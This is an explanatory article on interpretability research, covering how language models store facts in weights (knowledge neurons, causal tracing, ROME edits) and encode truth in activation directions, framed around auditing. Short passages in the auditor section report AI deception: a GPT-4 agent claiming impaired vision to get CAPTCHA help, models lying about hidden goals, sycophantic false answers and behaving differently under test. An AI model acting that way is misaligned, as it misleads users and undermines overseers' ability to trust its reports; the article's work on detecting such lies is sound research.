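# Where a language model's beliefs are located: facts stored in weights and directions that encode truth

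## Two claims about where a model's beliefs are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. After enough training, it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and people naturally say that it believes Paris is the capital of France. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to make this use of "believes" more precise by finding the part of the network that corresponds to the belief. Some look for the weights (numbers set during training) that store a fact. Others look for a pattern in the activations (numbers computed as the network processes text) that separates statements the model treats as true from statements it treats as false.

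Both groups can claim to have found where a model's beliefs are, but they point to different things. The difference matters to anyone auditing a model, which means checking what the model believes and whether its answers reflect those beliefs. Understanding each claim requires a basic picture of how these networks process a sentence.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this starting vector to a definition given without context. Apart from information about its position, "bank" gets the same vector beside a river as in a financial report. The vector then passes through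 a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result, so the vector at each token position accumulates information. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head compares a vector computed from the current position with vectors computed from earlier ones; where the match is close, it copies over some of what the earlier position holds. Attention is how the position of "is" in "The capital of France is" comes to carry anything about France. The other part, the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the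 feed-forward layer), transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of layer ℓ as

h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attnℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

where h is the residual stream and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any layer equals the starting vectors plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have added up to that point. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed to an answer.

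A standard MLP layer computes W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector into a larger set of units, the function f suppresses weak values, and the matrix W₂ brings the result back to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz use an idealised case to show how such a layer could hold a fact. Suppose one unit becomes active only when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and W₂ has a large weight connecting that unit to an output that stands for "in San Francisco". Then any mention of the bridge makes the layer add "in San Francisco" to the residual stream. In real networks, a concept rarely corresponds to a single unit. It usually corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of many units, and W₂ maps one direction to another for a great many facts at once.

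The entries of W₁, W₂ and the attention matrices are weights. Training fixes them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The vectors that the network computes, including the residual stream, are activations. They depend on the input and exist only while the network processes it. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, repeats a comparison of the weights to long-term memory and the activations to part of short-term memory.

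### The storage claim and the truth claim

The storage claim is that particular weights turn "The capital of France is" into "Paris", so that recall of this fact depends on them in a way that recall of other facts does not. Such a set of weights is a storage site. Researchers agree that everything a model can recall without outside help depends on its weights somehow, but they dispute whether a single fact depends on a few weights that a researcher could find. Jia and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about where to look. The first is that facts sit in the feed-forward layers, which work as a kind of lookup table: the rows of one matrix respond to patterns in the text, and the matching rows of the other push the output towards certain words. The second gives the larger role to attention. Other work suggests that the question is badly posed, because recall runs through a chain of components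 of both kinds.

The truth claim is that after a model reads "The capital of France is Rome.", its activations lie on the false side of a boundary that also separates true from false statements on other topics. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which should fall on the false side, and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", which should fall on the true side. The boundary is flat, so a single direction, called the truth direction, defines it. To classify a statement, one measures how far the activation vector extends along this direction and checks which side of a threshold it falls on.

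The claim would be far weaker without the clause about other topics, because a boundary that sorted only sentences about cities might reflect whether a city and a country tend to occur together. The direction must also track something other than probability, since a network trained to predict text will surely represent which continuations are probable. Negated statements help distinguish truth from probability. Given "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, although the resulting sentence is false. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the log probability that this model assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For Spanish–English translations, the figures were 0.95 and −0.89. A direction that tracked only probability would therefore tend to classify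 negated statements backwards.

Describing truth as a single "direction" is somewhat simplified. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that models represent truth in a two-dimensional space, with one dimension related to whether the sentence contains a negation. The truth claim can still hold as long as some boundary in that space separates true statements from false ones across topics.

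The storage claim concerns what the model can recall. The weights that link France to Paris are in a file on disk even when nothing is running. The truth claim concerns how the model classifies a statement it is given, and that classification exists only during a run. The classification also has causes in the weights. Beckmann and Queloz remark that, for such features in general, the activations reveal them, while the weights dispose the network to produce them. But these need not be the weights that store any one fact. An investigator who could read a storage site would learn the content, Paris, while one who reads a truth direction has to supply the statement and learns only whether the model classifies it as true.

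Both claims could be true together. Given "The capital of France is Rome", for example, a network might retrieve "Paris" from its weights and represent the mismatch with "Rome" as falsehood. But one claim could also hold without the other. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), a one-layer toy transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps but learned to separate true from false along a line only much later, so for a while it had stored facts and no truth direction. Arithmetic provides the opposite case. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) included equations such as "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48" among its true and false statements. A model that classifies this equation correctly has presumably calculated the answer, and there is no reason to expect its weights to store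 that equation at any particular site.

### Probes, patching and steering

The usual instrument for the truth claim is the linear probe. The experimenter runs many labelled statements through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. Poulis and colleagues read the final token, because attention allows that position to gather information from the whole sentence. Their probe is

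p(true) = sigmoid(w · (h − μ))

where h is the recorded activation, μ the average activation over the training statements, w the vector that the classifier learns, and the sigmoid a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is the truth direction at that layer. In the model they discuss most, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it has 4,096 entries, and there are 32 layers at which to look for one. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler recipe that needs no training: subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

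Researchers commonly score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every false statement scoring above every true one. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and got nearly perfect scores on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and did well only from the middle layers on. The early probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such feature could be "close association", as between Beijing and China.

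So a high score does not show what a probe has found or whether the model uses it. Activations have thousands of dimensions, which gives a classifier many chances to find an accidental pattern. Barez and colleagues describe one precaution, which is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. This guards against a probe that merely memorises, but it cannot show that later layers use the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and then following up with interventions.

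Activation patching is an intervention of this kind. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two worked examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and measured how strongly it favoured TRUE over FALSE. They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and saved the activations. Then they repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing the residual stream at one position and one layer with the one from the Toronto run. If the replacement pushed the answer towards TRUE, the activation at that spot influences the answer. One group of influential spots lay over the end of the statement, including the full stop, and they looked for a representation of truth there. Studies of where facts are stored use a version called causal tracing, in which the experimenter corrupts the subject's name and then restores single states to see which ones make the model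 recall the fact again.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the component is necessary for it. In a small worked example using the words "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring one neuron was enough to recover the behaviour, but the opposite test found three necessary components, including that neuron. So an experiment that recovers the answer "Paris" by restoring activations at one location does not show that the rest of the network is irrelevant to the fact.

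In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. The vector can be the probe's w, multiplied by a number that sets the strength. If adding it makes a model label false statements as true, and subtracting it does the reverse, then the direction influences the model's behaviour, which a probe's score alone cannot show. Marks and Tegmark reported effects of this sort. But Barez and colleagues point out that the added vector may shift several features at once, or produce the expected output through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

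*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude from each kind of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that this intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal. The same limits apply to truth. A probe can show that an observer could tell from the activations whether a statement is true, and patching and steering can show that changing the activations changes what the model goes on to output. Negative results need similar care because, as Barez and colleagues note, removing a piece of information may leave behaviour unchanged simply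 because the network holds it in more than one place.

### What an auditor wants to know

Marks and Tegmark aim to determine whether a model believes a given statement. Asking the model works for questions like the capital of France, but a false answer can have two explanations. The model may lack the correct information, or it may output a statement that it would label false in other contexts. Their examples include assistants that gave more false answers after reading that the user had little education, and an agent based on GPT-4 that got a person's help with a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision.

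*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a test of lie detection. In one case, a user states a harmful intention and asks a question, and the model denies knowing the answer. The denial is a lie only if the model does know, which an auditor can't tell from the reply alone. The auditor can sometimes find out by asking again under neutral conditions, if such conditions are available. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

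*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which reading a model's answers can't show whether it is lying. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one acquired that goal in training, so only that one is lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure. A probe reading the activations still told the two models apart with an AUROC of 0.995, although the probe was itself a small transformer and much more flexible than a linear probe.

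Hollinsworth and colleagues needed a working definition of belief to call one of those denials a lie. Under their definition, a model believes a statement if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once some pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model has done well in training on material that it could not have predicted without taking the statement to be true. None of these conditions refers to a storage site or a truth direction, so researchers can use them to test either claim without presupposing it.

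A model can also fail to report a belief when nothing pushes it to hide one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. When told that recent training had given them new information, true or false, the models had difficulty identifying the implanted claim in a single attempt. They did better when a second model questioned them over several turns, or when they were asked directly for "surprising beliefs". The experimenters attributed the second improvement to quirks of the training documents, which an auditor could not count on finding elsewhere.

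An auditor may therefore have two questions when a model's output denies knowledge of how to do something dangerous. The first is whether the knowledge is still in the weights, where another prompt or further training might bring it out. The second is whether the model represents the denial as false while producing it. The storage claim bears on the first question, and the truth claim bears on the second.

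## Tracing and ablation studies: which weights a fact depends on

An auditor checking whether a model's weights still contain some piece of knowledge needs some idea of which weights to examine. Researchers have searched for these weights by tracing how a fact reaches the output, and by ablation, or switching off parts of the network to see what the model can no longer recall. Most of this work builds on a proposal about MLP layers by Geva, Schuster and colleagues in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020).

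### MLP layers as key-value memories

The proposal begins with a rearrangement of the MLP formula. Call each of the layer's internal units a neuron. Neuron i has its own row of W₁, written kᵢ, and its own column of W₂, written vᵢ. The layer's output is then

MLP(h) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ + b₂, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The neuron's activation, mᵢ, is large when the residual stream h points in a similar direction to kᵢ, and it sets how much of vᵢ the layer adds. So kᵢ works like a key that matches certain inputs, and vᵢ like the value that a match retrieves. The same algebra holds for a network with random weights, so we need experiments to find out whether the keys and values correspond to anything recognisable.

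Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that most activated each of 160 neurons. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while the upper layers had more neurons for topics such as television shows. The researchers also converted each neuron's value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the neuron's most activating text. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

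However, "text about television shows" is a pattern, which is very different from a fact such as the capital of France. Single neurons also did not usually determine the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of those neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical reason to doubt that each fact has its own neuron, since models built that way store fewer facts per weight than real language models do.

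### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless looked for small groups of neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its normal value w̄ᵢ and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded:

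Attr(i) = w̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄ᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

Here P is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation has the value in brackets. The integral equals P(w̄ᵢ) − P(0), so the score is how much the probability of "Dublin" would drop if the neuron's activation were set to zero. Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, to discard those that respond to the wording.

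This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons", while facts with different relations shared almost none.

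Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so their figure of about four is limited evidence of how many neurons a fact depends on. The procedure could not have revealed that a fact depends on fifty. A 29% relative drop also leaves most of the probability intact, so much of the model's recall must depend on something else.

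In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, and found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. Silencing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less probable, though these words were not part of the search. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can also precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together. The interventions flipped at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

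Niu and colleagues say that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their grammar result does not quite establish this, because finding that MLP layers handle plurals does not show that facts are stored elsewhere. The result does undermine the assumption that this search picks out facts in particular. It picks out neurons that influence the choice between words, for whatever reason.

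### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a different approach. They asked at which token position, and in which layer, the model retrieves a fact. Causal tracing answers this with three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves all the activations.
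2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that make up "Space Needle". The model has now lost much of the information about which building the sentence concerns, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the saved activation at one position and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

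The indirect effect of the restored activation is the probability that it recovers:

IE = P_restored("Seattle") − P_corrupted("Seattle")

The total effect, P_clean − P_corrupted, is the probability lost to the corruption. In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so an activation that fully restored the original probability would have an indirect effect of 0.922.

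Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in the last layers, near the end of the prompt, recovered a good part of it, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. More surprisingly, they found a second group of influential activations much earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When they restored only what the MLP layers had added at that position, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

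Restoring an activation can't show by itself that the fact is stored in the MLP weights around layer 15. By that layer, the residual stream already carries information about which building the sentence names. If the network looked up the location of the Space Needle only at layer 30, restoring the clean state at layer 15 would still recover "Seattle", because the building's identity would be passed on to layer 30.

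To address part of this problem, Meng and colleagues again restored one state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in higher layers had nearly as much effect as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this change. This is good evidence that the middle MLP layers do essential processing of the subject's name, after which later layers no longer depend on them at that position.

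Even so, the experiment identifies only a stage of the computation, which involves many weights. Each MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL contains about ten million, and the same matrices process every other subject the model reads about. Tracing also does not usually isolate a single layer, because experimenters restore a window of adjacent layers; *Does Localization Inform Editing?* uses five by default. The early group of activations does not always appear, either. Niu and colleagues found no clear separation between early and late groups when they traced grammatical agreement and many facts.

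Meng and colleagues hypothesised that storage is localised. In their account, a middle MLP layer receives a representation of the subject and adds remembered properties of it. The contributions of several layers accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They treated the layer's whole set of neuron activations as the key, so a fact would not need its own neurons, and they conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. They then tested the hypothesis by altering weights with a method called ROME.

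### How attention takes part in recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes more fully what happens after the network has read the subject. The MLP layers add many attributes to the representation at the subject's position. For the Space Needle, these might include being a tower and being in Seattle. The rest of the prompt determines which attribute attention extracts. The researchers identified the critical connections by blocking attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention at one layer does not stop information that crossed between those positions at an earlier layer, though this would not make the connections they found less critical.

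On this account, "Seattle" depends on at least two sets of weights, those in the MLPs and those in the attention heads. The study found that attention heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so they do more than move information between positions. Ablating either set could therefore stop the model from answering. A failed answer is weak evidence that the fact is gone, however, because if only the extraction fails, "Seattle" may still be present at the subject's position, where the model might use it to answer another prompt.

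### Different wordings and different models

Causal tracing can point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is worded differently, which one would not expect if the fact had a single storage site. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe a software tool for experiments of this kind and use it to trace some facts in GPT-2 XL. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", although the model continued all three with "Paris". Two wordings of the Space Needle fact led to layers 18 and 14.

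These are a few examples from a demonstration, and Benz and colleagues note that the results did tend to fall in one region of the network. But two of the Eiffel Tower prompts show that the layer a trace picks out is not simply the layer where the weights hold the fact. Both begin "The Eiffel Tower", and GPT-2's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the activations over the name are identical in both prompts. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from how the network uses that information when it processes the rest of the sentence, or from random noise in the procedure.

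Tracing results also depend on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern of large effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had the largest effects.

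In a second test, Choe and colleagues held the attention outputs of the Qwen models at their corrupted values. Restoring a state still had nearly the same effect, which suggests, contrary to the first test, that attention was not essential. They judged that this test had failed to suppress attention properly, so they replaced it with a stronger one. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token, then counted how many of the model's top 50 words at that position were related in meaning to the subject. By this measure, attention again contributed more than the MLP layers in Qwen.

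Another explanation fits all three results. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a strong effect of the earliest attention layers in GPT-J, an open model, and a test suggesting that attention there does not carry much of the recall. The researchers suggested that early attention assembles the subject's name. In "Space Needle", for example, "Needle" means little until attention has brought in "Space". If the same is true of Qwen, restoring the early attention outputs would supply an intact name, and setting them to zero would prevent the network from recognising the subject. Holding them at corrupted values would matter less once the experimenter had restored a state that already contained the name. Choe and colleagues have therefore shown that an auditor can't assume a layer number found in GPT-2 applies to Qwen, but it is much less clear whether Qwen's attention weights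 store the facts.

### Taking the weights apart

Tracing works on activations, and leaves the step from activations to weights as an inference. Parameter decomposition starts with the weights. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A training procedure looks for pieces that add up to the original weight matrix, such that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. Each piece responds to one direction in its input (v_c) and writes one direction to its output (u_c).

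Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this method to GPT-2 small with only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition used 96 pieces. In the first MLP layer, two pieces were active only for parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original network sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for that athlete and lowered it much less for the other. They suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer, well before the middle layers that causal tracing had implicated.

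That may be right, but the comparison between two athletes doesn't show whether a piece links Kobe Bryant to basketball or helps the network recognise Kobe Bryant. A clearer result is that after they removed the golf direction, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". Getting from Woods to golf therefore depends on at least partly different weights than getting from golf to Woods, even though a person would call them one piece of knowledge.

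A decomposition can also mislead if its pieces reproduce the network's output without matching its mechanism. For example, two pieces might cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing and both look irrelevant. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that no earlier application of the method had adequately tested for this. Their version searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. They applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The resulting decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs roughly 205 at each token position.

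The result is still approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues turned down unneeded pieces at random, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training, and a long enough search for damaging combinations made its output diverge completely. Their detailed case studies concern gendered pronouns and closing brackets, and their hand-made edit changes predictions about emotions, so none of these tests whether facts begin in the first MLP layer. By making the method more trustworthy, they have also given a reason to treat the earlier result about the two athletes as provisional.

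### Different weights for different tasks

The studies so far mostly ask the model to complete a sentence. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a fact depends on the same weights when the model uses it for a different task. Their tasks included completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing among several answers, picking out the wrong answer, and judging whether a statement is true or false (verification).

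They first looked at training. OLMo 3 is a family of open models with saved versions from many points in training, and Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 versions of the 7-billion-weight model. If all tasks drew on one store, a fact that the model could already recall in one task should be available in any other task that it had learned to perform. In symbols,

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(·, t))

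where E(f, t) is the point at which fact f becomes reliable on task t, E(f, t̄) the earliest point at which it becomes reliable on any other task, and E(·, t) the point at which the model becomes competent at task t in general. Competence meant getting at least a quarter of the facts reliably right. Of 1,031 pairs of a fact and a task, 47.9% violated the prediction. In a model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

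These violations do not rule out a common store. Choosing "Paris" from four options is easier than producing it unaided, so a weakly stored fact might be enough for the first task but not the second. The data partly fit this explanation. Facts that the model first handled in multiple-choice form often failed to appear in open recall, while facts it first handled in open recall transferred to other tasks more often. Elhelo and colleagues then used ablation to test whether the tasks depend on different weights.

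For each fact and task, they trained a mask that selects a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. They required three things of the set:

- **Necessity:** setting its activations to zero should reduce the model to guessing on that fact in that task.
- **Sufficiency:** after the experimenters replace the subject's name with meaningless letters, restoring the activations of this set alone should bring back the answer.
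- **Specificity:** neither intervention should affect the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.

They tested the masks on wordings not used to train them. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Restoring a set's activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the name was missing. The pattern held for the other relations and models they tried, including Gemma-2-27B, where the drops ranged from 10% to 93%.

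Elhelo and colleagues argue against the idea that the model has a common store of facts and a separate mechanism for each task that reads from it. If it did, ablating the reading mechanism would damage every fact in that task, and ablating the store would damage the fact in every task, but they observed neither effect. Their main experiment forced the sets of neurons for different tasks to be disjoint. When they dropped this requirement, the neurons common to two tasks still made up only about 5% of those in either set.

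However, the method is biased towards finding task-specific weights, because the training rewards a mask for leaving other tasks alone, and the mask therefore tends to exclude weights that several tasks share. The experiment shows that task-specific weights exist and that recall depends on them, sometimes heavily. It does not rule out shared weights, which could still contribute a lot when the drop is only 29%. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute in ways their masks do not capture. They also restricted the ablations to facts the model could already handle in every task, so the results describe well-known facts.

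The ablations were less effective when the model reasoned in writing before answering. For facts about which country a landmark is in, ablating a task's own set reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model more sensitive to ablating other tasks' sets, which suggests that it reaches the fact by several routes. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model has lost a fact just because it can no longer answer a direct question.

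The contrast between verification and open recall matters most for the truth claim. In the official-language experiment, after the components the model needed to name a country's language were ablated, it could still judge statements about that language almost as accurately as before. The two abilities are not completely separate, though. Elhelo and colleagues scored how entangled each set of components is with other facts and tasks, where 0 means that ablating the set removes its target completely and affects nothing else. Verification had the highest average score, 0.25, compared with 0.12 for open questions.

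Verification also came late in training. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model became competent at filling in blanks after about 70,000 steps and at open questions after 85,000, but at verification only in the final stage of pretraining. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model also memorised facts before it separated true statements from false ones. However, OLMo's delay may reflect the time it took to learn to answer "True" or "False" on request.

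A truth probe reads activations while the model processes a complete statement, which is much closer to verification than to open recall. Elhelo and colleagues did not measure a truth direction, so we don't know from their work whether it depends on the weights they found for verification. But given their results, we can't assume that the weights that produce "Paris" as an answer also lead the model to classify "The capital of France is Paris" as true.

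## Weight-editing experiments: whether changing the site changes the fact

If a model uses partly different weights to recall a fact and to verify it, then rewriting the fact at one site may change some of its answers and not others. Researchers test this by editing the weights at a suspected storage site so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, and then checking which other answers change. Meng and colleagues designed their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test their hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts. Later researchers have used ROME and its successors to argue both for and against that hypothesis.

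### The rank-one edit

ROME changes a single matrix W, the W₂ of one middle MLP layer. It treats W as an associative memory, a matrix that turns each of many key vectors into a matching value vector. The key k for a subject is the vector of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. The layer then adds the value Wk, plus the constant b₂, to the residual stream. The assumption is that W minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K are the keys already in use and the columns of V are their values.

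To change a fact, ROME looks for a new matrix W + Δ that turns k into a chosen new value v* and adds as little error as possible for the other keys. Because W already minimises the error, the error that Δ adds is ‖ΔK‖², which depends on the keys only through the matrix C = KKᵀ. Minimising it under the condition Δk = v* − Wk gives ΔC = Λkᵀ for some column vector Λ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition then fixes Λ, and the result is

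new W = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The column vector v* − Wk is the desired output minus the current one. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how much of that difference the edit adds to the output for each input. C records which directions are common among keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse makes the edit respond less to directions that many other keys share. Dividing by the denominator, a single number, ensures that the output for k changes by exactly the full difference. A column multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit therefore shifts all outputs along the same line.

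A small example shows how the edit can affect other facts. Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that each key is its own value, and let k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The difference v* − Wk is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It turns k into (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) is orthogonal to k and keeps its output, (0, 1). But the key (0.8, 0.6) overlaps with k, and its output changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). If that key belonged to another tower in Seattle, the edit would also change what the layer adds for that tower.

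The activations at the end of "Space Needle" vary with the text before it, so Meng and colleagues average them over 50 short random prefixes to get k. They use gradient search to find v*, a vector that makes the network answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at the end of the name. The search penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a". They choose v* because it produces the desired answer, without examining how the network represented Seattle.

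Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well on reworded prompts, but its score for similar subjects fell to 40.4%. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model called him the inventor of the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it also made before the edit. Each edit works in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs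 a separate edit.

MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to directions orthogonal to knowledge that the experimenter wants to preserve. In the example above, replacing the row vector (1, 0) with (1, −4/3) would leave the output for the key (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. The edit would still map k to v*, but it would now move the output for (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33). No edit in two dimensions can change the output for k while protecting both of the other keys, but a real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an edit there can protect many more.

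### Tracing results do not predict edit success

Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and token positions. On average, it worked best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the early group of influential activations. They took this agreement as confirmation that the MLP layers there store facts.

Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that tracing places there. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly, and edited each at nine different layers. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

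rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

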